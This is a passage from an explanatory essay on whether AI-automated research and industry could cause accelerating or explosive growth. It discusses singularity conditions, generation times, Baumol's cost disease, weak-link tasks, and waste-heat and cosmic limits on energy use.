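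All these ranges include 1, so the data don't establish whether automated software research would speed up or slow down. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the last interval and found a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. When it is, the median wait for a singularity is 17 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7% exceed ten. These figures come from one assumed distribution, and Li and colleagues do not offer them as a forecast.

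The feedback is probably stronger when it includes hardware. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of research input in computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, which agrees with the chip figure in the table. If robots also built the chip factories, twice as many robots could build twice as much, even without new ideas. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% if machines also make the chips. These estimates are judgements that leave out regulation and war. The stronger loops also run more slowly, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

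### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The condition λ > β produces a singularity only because Jones's equation raises A to a power. For any equation dA/dt = f(A) with f always positive and a starting level A₀, Ord's test of adding up the time for each small gain becomes the integral

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

which is finite only if there is a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same test, which mathematicians call the Osgood condition. They suggest limits on electricity and computing that would keep the integral infinite.

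The double exponential, f(A) = A·ln A, has no singularity because u = ln A follows du/dt = u and so grows only exponentially. If f(A) is A·(ln A)² instead, du/dt = u², so u grows hyperbolically and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Both equations could easily fit a noisy record of growth.

Ord later discovered that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred A·ln A in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose equations led to a singularity. Kurzweil objected that it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world, and he thought double-exponential growth was already visible in the historical record. The objection is sound, but it doesn't favour A·ln A, because the double exponential it produces also exceeds every finite bound, so both equations must eventually fail if the world is finite.

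### Rounds that take time

In practice, someone has to test an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help with further research. Ord therefore lets A rise in steps, one for each round of the loop.

Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A grows very fast but is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount. If A instead grows continuously from the same start, following dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after six months.

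By Ord's theorem, if round n takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to A, there is a singularity if and only if the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Both conditions are needed because only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date if the times have an infinite sum, and A has a ceiling if the gains have a finite sum, however many rounds there are.

Large gains per round can't produce a singularity unless the rounds also shorten fast enough. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds last a year, six months, four months and so on. The sum of these times has no bound, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the total gain has no bound but the times add up to about 100.6 years, so A becomes infinite at the end of that period.

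Doubling time, the usual measure of fast growth, does not show this difference. A one-month round that doubles A and a two-month round that quadruples it both give a doubling time of one month. In the example with yearly rounds, the doubling time shrinks toward zero, but the generation time stays at a year. Similarly, Davidson and Hadshar's ever cheaper robots can reach infinite numbers in five years only if the time needed to build one also shrinks to zero.

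### Solomonoff's machines

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, published a simple model of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every 24 months and computers take over the research behind this progress. After the first doubling, the computers do the same research in half the time, so the second doubling takes 12 months, the third 6 and the fourth 3. The total approaches 48 months, when computing speed would become infinite.

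Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The table shows computing speed with and without this minimum.

| Month | No floor | Floor of three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

For the first 45 months the two columns are identical. After that, computing speed with the floor doubles every three months. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it is still 16-fold a year, compared with 41% a year before computers took over the research. With a floor of one month, growth would eventually be 4,096-fold a year. A floor on the generation time rules out a singularity, but growth can still be far too fast for people to keep up with.

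Solomonoff assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of research, which is not true of chips. With the chip values for λ and β, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the one before instead of half as long, and the singularity comes after about 56 months. With the values for the whole economy, successive doublings take 24 months, then 96, then 384, so growth keeps slowing and there is no singularity.

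Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time without computing speed doubling at each one. If the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 39.5 months. If it works only n times as fast, they take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

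### A fixed delay

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the idea equation itself. They suppose that an improvement makes researchers more productive only after a delay D, while ideas get harder to find immediately:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. If B stands for A^β and r for λ/β, the equation becomes

dB/dt = βck^λ·B(t−D)^r

The right-hand side contains only the value of B at an earlier time. During the first interval of length D, we know that value from the starting conditions and it is finite, so B is still finite at the end of the interval. The same argument applies to every later interval. B therefore never becomes infinite, however large r is and however short the delay.

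If r is above 1, however, growth never stops accelerating. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r during each delay. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, A might rise from 100 to 10,000 in one 6.4-month period and to 100 million in the next.

Solomonoff's machines with a floor, by contrast, end up growing exponentially, because each of his rounds delivers one doubling, whereas here each round delivers a larger multiple than the last. The shortest possible round therefore determines whether a singularity can occur, while the gain per round determines whether growth keeps accelerating. The proof also requires all feedback to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help research instantly.

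Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from such a delay. His model borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the number of people each patient infects. Here it compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is 1.5, each improvement leads to one and a half times as much further improvement. More staff or computers can speed up research, but they cannot make the effect of an improvement grow more than 1.5-fold per development cycle, or 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle.

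### How short the rounds could become

Training a leading AI model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues, and smaller adjustments after training take much less time. Factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but they need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that training runs could get faster, because algorithmic progress has made training and experiments more efficient in the past. If each model cut the time needed to develop its successor by 10%, starting from three months, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. The 25th would take about a week and would be finished after almost 28 months.

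Each feedback loop could become much faster, but Ord expects that a generation will always take some minimum time. An AI system can already rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but this doesn't change the underlying model, so the gains soon run out. Loops that change more take longer, up to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Forethought's evidence shows that rounds can get shorter, but it doesn't show that they can keep getting shorter without limit.

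Ord sketches a path with four phases. In the first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. In the second, as machines take over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. In the third, the rounds cannot get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines. In the fourth, capability approaches a ceiling. The last two phases together form a logistic curve. The third phase requires each round to improve capability by a constant factor, which he finds plausible but does not derive.

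The S-curve view would be partly right about this path, because it ends in a logistic curve. But a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to data from the first phase would miss the change of pace and probably put the ceiling far too low. The acceleration might also stop much sooner. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number falls below 1 as researchers exhaust one approach, and a new approach can raise it again.

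### What an observer could detect

Returns measured over a finite range cannot settle whether a singularity is coming. Suppose that growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola. He still counts accelerating growth as some evidence for a singularity. He also suggests that leading laboratories should report their generation times, which bear on the question more directly.

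Another difficulty is that the shape of growth depends on the measure. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and both may be reasonable measures of the same progress. For example, the standard rating for chess programs is logarithmic, so their steady improvement on it means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A machine that fails once in 1,000 tasks runs for 1,000 tasks between failures on average. If it stopped failing, this average would become infinite, but its success rate would only have risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord says that the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is somewhat like this. It measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they take humans. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability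 on a certain kind of task, not infinite intelligence.

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both how often improvements came at the start and how much each one would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. The table shows how long the observer must wait to keep the chance of error at or below 5% for the illustrative values of λ and β.

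| Each improvement raises A | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| by 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| by 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| twofold | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but only very late if it consists of a few large ones.

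Real observers would do worse, partly because they can't be sure what counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues give a recent example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal AI model had produced, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Counting the manuscripts would not show how many help anyone do further research.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

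Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They calculate how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the rate of further improvements. They add the direct effect, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation, to the effect of having more capable AI models to help with research. If the total exceeds 1%, progress accelerates even without more people or computers.

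They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI tools help engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision) became available. That is too weak at present, but they find ample evidence that the feedback has been getting stronger. They describe the calculation as rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

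This does not contradict estimates that put λ/β above 1. In the fully automated equation, doubling the software's efficiency doubles all research labour, so the effect through AI models has its full strength, λ. The effect is weaker today because people still do part of the work, so a laboratory could be below the threshold now and cross it as automation advances, even if ideas become no easier to find.

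The laboratories' own figures are less informative about the strength of the feedback. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent activity per human workday by mid-August 2026. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful research they did. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also increased and that people still had to steer the work.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of the growing use of such tools. Some people see the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper. Both groups could be right about the tools themselves, since spreadsheets and machine tools also helped people make better tools. They disagree about whether the feedback will become strong enough to sustain acceleration.

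Rapid progress alone can't show which group is right. Burtsev notes that a laboratory with enough staff and computers can advance quickly even if its reproduction number is below 1, while one with a number slightly above 1 may at first seem to be making ordinary progress. Measurements inside a single laboratory can also mislead, because they miss improvements that spread between laboratories. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, with a reproduction number of 0.6, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1.

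## Whether something that cannot be multiplied holds the rest back

Self-reinforcing growth multiplies only the inputs that reinvestment can buy. If production also needs an input that reinvestment cannot buy more of, output may level off even while machines keep multiplying. People who expect an industrial explosion think machines will be able to replace whatever stays scarce. Many growth economists expect that some work will need people for a long time, and that this will slow everything else down.

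### Complements and substitutes

Suppose output is 2KL/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, and L stays at 1. With one machine, output is 1. With ten it is about 1.8, and with a hundred it is about 1.98. It stays below 2 however many machines are added. Machines and workers are complements here, meaning each is of little use without the other.

Now suppose machines are good substitutes for workers, so that output is (½√K + ½√L)². With L fixed at 1, ten machines produce 4.3 units and a hundred produce 30. Output has no upper limit, because each further machine adds at least a quarter of a unit.

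The ceiling of 2 has nothing to do with ore or energy. It would be there on an infinite planet with free machines.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use σ% more machines per worker. σ is 1/2 in the first formula and 2 in the second. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes plentiful loses so much value per unit that its share of income falls. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, going from one machine to ten cuts the machines' share from 50% to 9% in the first formula and raises it to 76% in the second.

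### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described this effect in an economy where some work improves quickly and other work hardly at all. Suppose 50 people weave cloth and 50 teach. Each month, a weaver makes one bolt and a teacher gives one course, and customers want equal numbers of each. Then a new loom makes weavers ten times as productive. About nine weavers can now make enough cloth to match the courses that the other 91 people teach, so the economy produces about 91 of each instead of 50. That is 1.8 times as much, as in the first formula with K at 10.

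Schools have to pay teachers as much as weavers earn, or the teachers will leave. A course therefore becomes ten times as expensive as a bolt, although teaching takes no more work than before. Cloth falls from 50% of spending to 9%. If looms keep improving by 5% a year, they now add less than half a per cent a year to total output, compared with 2.5% at the start. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

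Computers seem to follow this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over those years, but its price fell even faster.

### Automating one task after another

Aghion and his co-authors divide production into many tasks, all of them necessary. People do a share f of the tasks, and machines do the rest. With σ at 1/2 and both inputs spread evenly over their tasks, output is

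Y = 1/((1 − f)²/K + f²/L)

Output stays below L/f² however many machines there are, where L is what the workers could produce alone and f is the share of tasks they still do. If machines take over half the tasks, the limit is four times L. It doubles once because the workers concentrate on half as many tasks, and again because the other half no longer limits output.

The limit rises as f falls. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at 2%. Machines end up doing nearly all the tasks, but their owners receive only about a third of all income. The other two-thirds goes to the people doing the last few tasks. This result requires investment to keep up with automation. If automation is fast enough, machines become the scarce input and their owners' share of income approaches 100%.

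The same reasoning applies to research. Aghion and colleagues find that if some research tasks always need people, automating the others brings a one-time gain, but long-run growth still depends on the number of researchers. If machines do all the research, their model has a singularity.

In their model, a singularity does not require complete automation when σ is exactly 1. If machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, a singularity occurs when β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below 1. With Jones's estimate of 3 for β, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of both kinds of task.

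### Weak links and physical work

Jones and Tonetti call necessary tasks weak links, because a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. The weak links soon limit the gain from better machines for the same tasks, so most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks.

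Their model automates both production and research. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026) gives an example of such a link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

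Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary, and one input is especially shaky because they measured how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the timing. Their fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, whereas the blog post predicts at least 30% because machines will take over tasks sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

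Pascual Restrepo reached a different long-run result in a 2025 paper. He assumes that computers can do any human task with a finite amount of computing. As computing power grows, machines eventually do all the work that further growth depends on. Wages settle at what it would cost to do the same work by computer, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

Bara (2025) replies in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that physical work may be much harder to automate. The paradox in the title is that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are often harder for machines than mathematics. In his example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Between those two points, labour receives half of all income.

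The dates in Bara's example mean little because he puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second but starts the example with 10^22 per year, about 30 million times less. His distinction between work that takes a lot of computing and work that machines can never do matters more. If physical work takes a large but finite amount of computing and computing power keeps growing, people's role is temporary. Their role is permanent only if some essential task can never be automated or if computing power has a ceiling. If machines can never do the physical work but computing power keeps growing, output in his example still has no ceiling, because he sets σ at 1. Output then grows half as fast as computing power.

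Binder doubts that physical work is a separate obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and now also use them for surgery, so the hardware can already do skilled work when someone competent controls it. He argues that a system able to do every kind of remote work could also control such arms. His argument does not establish whether it could do so cheaply enough.

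### How far output could grow first

If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder expects production to grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The people who used to do the other nineteen tasks would be free to help with the twentieth. That is the strictest case, in which every product needs fixed amounts of every task. With some substitution, more growth is possible, because producers can use extra machine work to save human work. The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use for this comes to

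(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times output could grow if the automated tasks cost nothing.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 7 | 16 | about 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 | about 22,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are often higher; Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti point out that these estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves must be lower. They are right that it must be lower, but even at 0.3, weak links of this kind would let output grow 72-fold with 5% of tasks left to people.

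Whether the expansion is explosive depends on how long it takes. A twentyfold increase over ten years means growth of 35% a year, but over forty years it means less than 8%. The size of the expansion depends on whether the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. A former truck driver cannot replace a surgeon, so if the last 5% of tasks need rare skills, the room for growth is smaller than the table suggests.

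Binder adds that, by the time output had grown twentyfold, someone would probably have automated the last tasks too. Erdil and Besiroglu show how much those last tasks matter. If σ is 1/2 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth looks ordinary for decades and then rises sharply near the end. Cutting the share of tasks left to people from 100% to 99% raises output by 2%. Cutting it from 10% to 9% raises output by 23%, and cutting it from 2% to 1% quadruples output.

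In the simulation with steady growth, machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year instead. If that fraction is 1%, the limit on output rises by 2% a year forever. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart early on. After 20 years, people do 80% of tasks under the first and 82% under the second. After 95 years, the shares are 5% and 38%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the last tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones, and past automation gives little information about that.

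### Hammond's case

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond expects artificial intelligence to transform the economy but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. His first objection is that multiplying workers makes each one less valuable. He cites Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps their wages low. He expects the same to happen with artificial researchers, so the returns to research would fall from the levels measured so far toward zero.

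The comparison with Qatar is weak, because migrants arrive without new land or factories to work in. In an automated economy, machines, buildings and robots would multiply together. But his doubt about research is reasonable. The measured returns come from human researchers whose number grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the same returns would hold with a thousand times as many researchers.

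Hammond also denies that a firm's increasing returns add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to find better ways of making pizza, but eventually its customers have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and the discoveries are of little use for making those. Young made a similar argument about product lines. This argument weakens the case for acceleration, but it does not affect Binder's growth rates, which assume no discoveries.

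Productivity may also grow by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, as the economist Thomas Philippon has argued. On this account, a new general-purpose technology such as electricity raises the yearly amount, so artificial intelligence would bring a burst of faster growth, after which the growth rate would gradually fall again. Hammond doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss. They answer that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year. He replies that China started from a low base, and that accelerating a car from 60 to 600 miles an hour is much more dangerous than from 0 to 60.

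### Nine objections and their weights

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that artificial intelligence can do most or all human work.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
| --- | --- |
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs that investment cannot multiply | 10–33% |
| Slow automation of the harder tasks | 10–33% |
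| Difficulty in making AI systems do what people intend | 10–33% |
| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People's preference for human work | 1–10% |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

Even if each objection is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the combined chance that at least one does can be high. If each of the first five has a 20% chance of preventing it, each of the last four has a 5% chance, and the objections are independent, the probability that none of them does is 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, since very capable machines would probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That is partly why they put the chance of explosive growth at about even.

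Unreliable AI systems would limit growth like any other bottleneck, because people would still have to supervise them or make decisions. If people had to do this in a quarter of all tasks and σ were 1/3, output could grow only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that unreliability might well prevent explosive growth.

### Land, law and satisfied customers

Mill and the other classical economists treated land as the scarce input, and more machines do not produce more of it. People have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If buildings needed land in proportion to output, output could grow 67-fold before using all of it, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year. The practical limit is closer because that growth would eliminate farms and forests, though taller buildings would move it further off.

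Erdil and Besiroglu also consider bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. After the invention of farming, growth accelerated about 30-fold before slow population growth became a bottleneck. A rule of thumb applied to this single case gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates tenfold again. They settle on a lower figure because the returns to capital and labour together are now well above what their model requires.

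Regulation could create a bottleneck where technology has removed one. If the law requires a human judge in every court and a human doctor in every hospital, those tasks stay with people however good the machines are. For such rules to limit world output, most countries would have to keep them for decades. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out both, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. A rule that voters want, such as the right to a human judge, may last longer than those bans, which kept machines from buyers who wanted them.

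Hammond thinks demand could run out. People have only 24 hours a day to use what they buy, and the comedian Jay Leno, for example, owns more cars than he can really use. People may also care more about status as they grow richer, and producing more goods cannot put everyone in the top tenth. These limits apply to what households want to buy, but not to what rival states or firms might build.

Some customers will also insist on human work. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think that customers might have this preference for 5 to 10% of tasks and that σ is about 0.7 for consumers, which would still allow growth of more than a thousandfold.

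### Which observations would separate the sides

The number of tasks left to people is a better guide to which side is right than slow growth over the next decade, which both sides' models can produce. An explosion becomes likely if machines keep taking over about as many tasks each year even when few remain, but the economy may stay on the steady path if each further task takes longer to automate.

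The cost of human work is another test of whether it limits growth. If the tasks left to people are bottlenecks, their price should rise relative to machine-made goods, and labour should keep a large share of income. If machines can replace people everywhere, wages should fall toward the cost of running a machine, as in Restrepo's model. A high wage alone is weak evidence of a bottleneck. Hammond notes that baristas in Washington earn far more than workers in India because rich customers like having a person pour their coffee, although machines can already do it.

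How much the remaining work holds back growth also depends on how easily people can move into it. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and find that cost disease takes away little of the total if workers and capital can move freely between industries, or if customers readily switch to products that have become cheaper. Rising pay for nurses while many programmers are unemployed would suggest that neither condition holds.

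Measures of total output could mislead either side, because national income could show no explosion while steel and power production show one. If σ is 1/2 and manufactured goods become a hundred times cheaper relative to services, people buy ten times as many goods per unit of services but spend a tenth as much on them relative to services. Factory output could therefore soar while manufacturing shrinks as a share of the economy. Coey (2025) argues that stagnant overall growth is compatible with radical change in many industries and large gains in living standards. Binder makes the same point about physical production, counting machines and electricity instead of money.

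## Where the physical limits lie, and whether value can outgrow them

Even if machines could do every job and reinvestment could multiply every input, industry would still give off heat. Critics of the argument from physical limits mostly accept this, but reply that people can get more and more value from the same energy and matter, so a limit on energy use need not limit growth.

### The waste-heat limit

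Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A lathe's motor warms up, and most of the work of cutting metal heats the tool and the shavings. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more.

People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power on average, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical rate and means a tenfold increase every century. At that rate, waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight in about 380 years. If energy use doubled every year, this would take less than 13.

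Murphy's equation for the Earth's average surface temperature, in kelvins, comes to

T = 255·(1 + h)^(1/4) + 33

where h is the ratio of waste heat to absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. The 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases, which he keeps constant.

| Waste heat relative to absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
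| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.6°C | 180 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 6°C | 280 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 48°C | 380 | 12.6 |
| 216% | 85°C, to the boiling point of water | 410 | 13.7 |

A tenfold error in the estimated ceiling on energy use changes the date we reach it by 100 years if energy use grows 2.3% a year, but by only 3.3 years if it doubles every year.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits do not convincingly calculate how much growth those limits allow. The calculation is easy for waste heat. If energy use grew by 30% a year, which is their threshold for explosive growth in output, then in about 24 years waste heat would reach a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Waste heat would therefore allow explosive growth on Earth, but only for a few decades.

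Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Their limit is the supply of sunlight. On his blog, Do the Math, Murphy imagined panels covering all land and turning a fifth of the light into electricity. They would supply about 7,000 terawatts, 350 times present use, and growth of 2.3% a year would reach that level in about 255 years. (He gave 275 years because he started from a lower figure for present use.)

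Fusion plants would not depend on sunlight, but they would add heat. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), fusion that produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

### How soon the limit could matter

Murphy uses the calculation about boiling oceans to show that past growth in energy use can't continue for long, not as a forecast. He thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

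In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) re-examine how soon waste heat would limit growth. They first propose a stricter limit, because warming could start a runaway greenhouse effect well before the oceans boiled. Evaporating water would trap more heat, which would cause more evaporation. Climate models suggest that starting this process would take between 10% and 21% more sunlight than the Earth receives now. If waste heat has the same effect as extra sunlight, growth of 2.3% a year would reach that threshold in about 300 years, compared with about 400 for the oceans to boil.

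They then question the growth rate. The growth rate of energy use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. Between 1965 and 2020, these three rates were 1.54%, 1.73% and 1.20% a year, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. The table shows what happens if output per unit of energy keeps rising by 1.20% a year.

| Population growth | Growth in income per person | Growth in energy use | Years until the limit |
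| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.73% | 0.53% | about 1,500–2,000 |
| 0% | 1.20% | 0% | never |
| −0.53% | 1.73% | 0% | never |

Most demographers expect population growth to stop this century, so Murphy's 2.3% growth rate is probably too high for the distant future. But for growth never to reach a physical limit, output per unit of energy would have to keep rising forever. After 1,000 years, each unit of energy would have to produce about 150,000 times as much value as today.

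A second model in the paper lets technical progress change. Output is proportional to A·K^0.54·L^0.44·P^0.02, where A is technology, K is capital, L is the number of workers and P is power. Abbot and Malani estimate the exponents from data for countries that produce about 94% of world output. Technology follows Jones's idea equation. They assume that output, capital and the workforce keep growing at recent rates, and calculate how much power that growth would require.

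The date depends heavily on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 2.5, the limit arrives in less than 100 years, and with β at 1.1 in less than 200. With β at 1, it is more than 1,000 years away, and with β at 0.9 it never arrives.

This sensitivity comes largely from the small exponent on power. If technology falls 0.1% short of what the assumed growth in output requires, the economy needs about 5% more power to make up the difference. A real economy would probably grow more slowly instead. The earliest dates are therefore weak evidence that slow research would lead to overheating.

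The small exponent also implies that halving the world's power supply would reduce output by only 1.4%, and losing 99% of it would reduce output by about 9%. The second figure is hard to believe, since losing that much power would stop most factories, farms and transport. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that production functions of this type break the laws of thermodynamics, but think better ones would give equally uncertain dates.

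They conclude, with great uncertainty, that growth might continue on Earth for 1,000 years or more. They agree with Murphy that physical limits exist, and note that if the population grew by 1% a year, human bodies would weigh as much as the Earth in about 3,000 years. Unlike Murphy, they think income per person has no such limit.

### Beyond the Earth

If industry moved into space, waste heat would no longer limit it, and far more energy would be available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that solar farms that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work would supply more than a billion times present energy use.

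The Sun's total output is about 2 × 10^13 times the power people use now. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would require all of that output in about 1,300 years, and the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy 1,100 years later. If energy use doubled every year, industry would need the Sun's whole output in 44 years.

The speed of light limits how quickly anyone could collect the energy of the galaxy, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross. If ships left in all directions at the speed of light, after t years they could have reached everything within t light years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, so the volume within reach grows by 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years, and 0.03% after 10,000 years. Anything that grows exponentially keeps the same growth rate, so it must eventually outgrow this volume.

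Near the Sun, there is about one star for every 250 cubic light years. Suppose each shone as brightly as the Sun, although most are much dimmer, and the ships left when industry was already using all the Sun's output. If industry's energy use then grew by 2.3% a year, it would permanently exceed the output of all the stars within reach after about 670 years. If it doubled every year, industry would need the energy of 19 Suns by the time its first ship reached the nearest star, 4.2 light years away.

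Even growth proportional to the cube of time could not continue forever. The galaxy is a thin disc, so ships spreading outward would soon reach fewer new stars than they would in a sphere. The expansion of the universe is also accelerating, so ships leaving today could never reach galaxies more than about 17 billion light years away.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applies a similar argument to economic output instead of energy. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could reach another galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

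Faster growth would have to stop sooner. Karnofsky estimates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years. Hanson, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, assumes that output keeps doubling every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10^200 in 10,000 years.

### Better recipes

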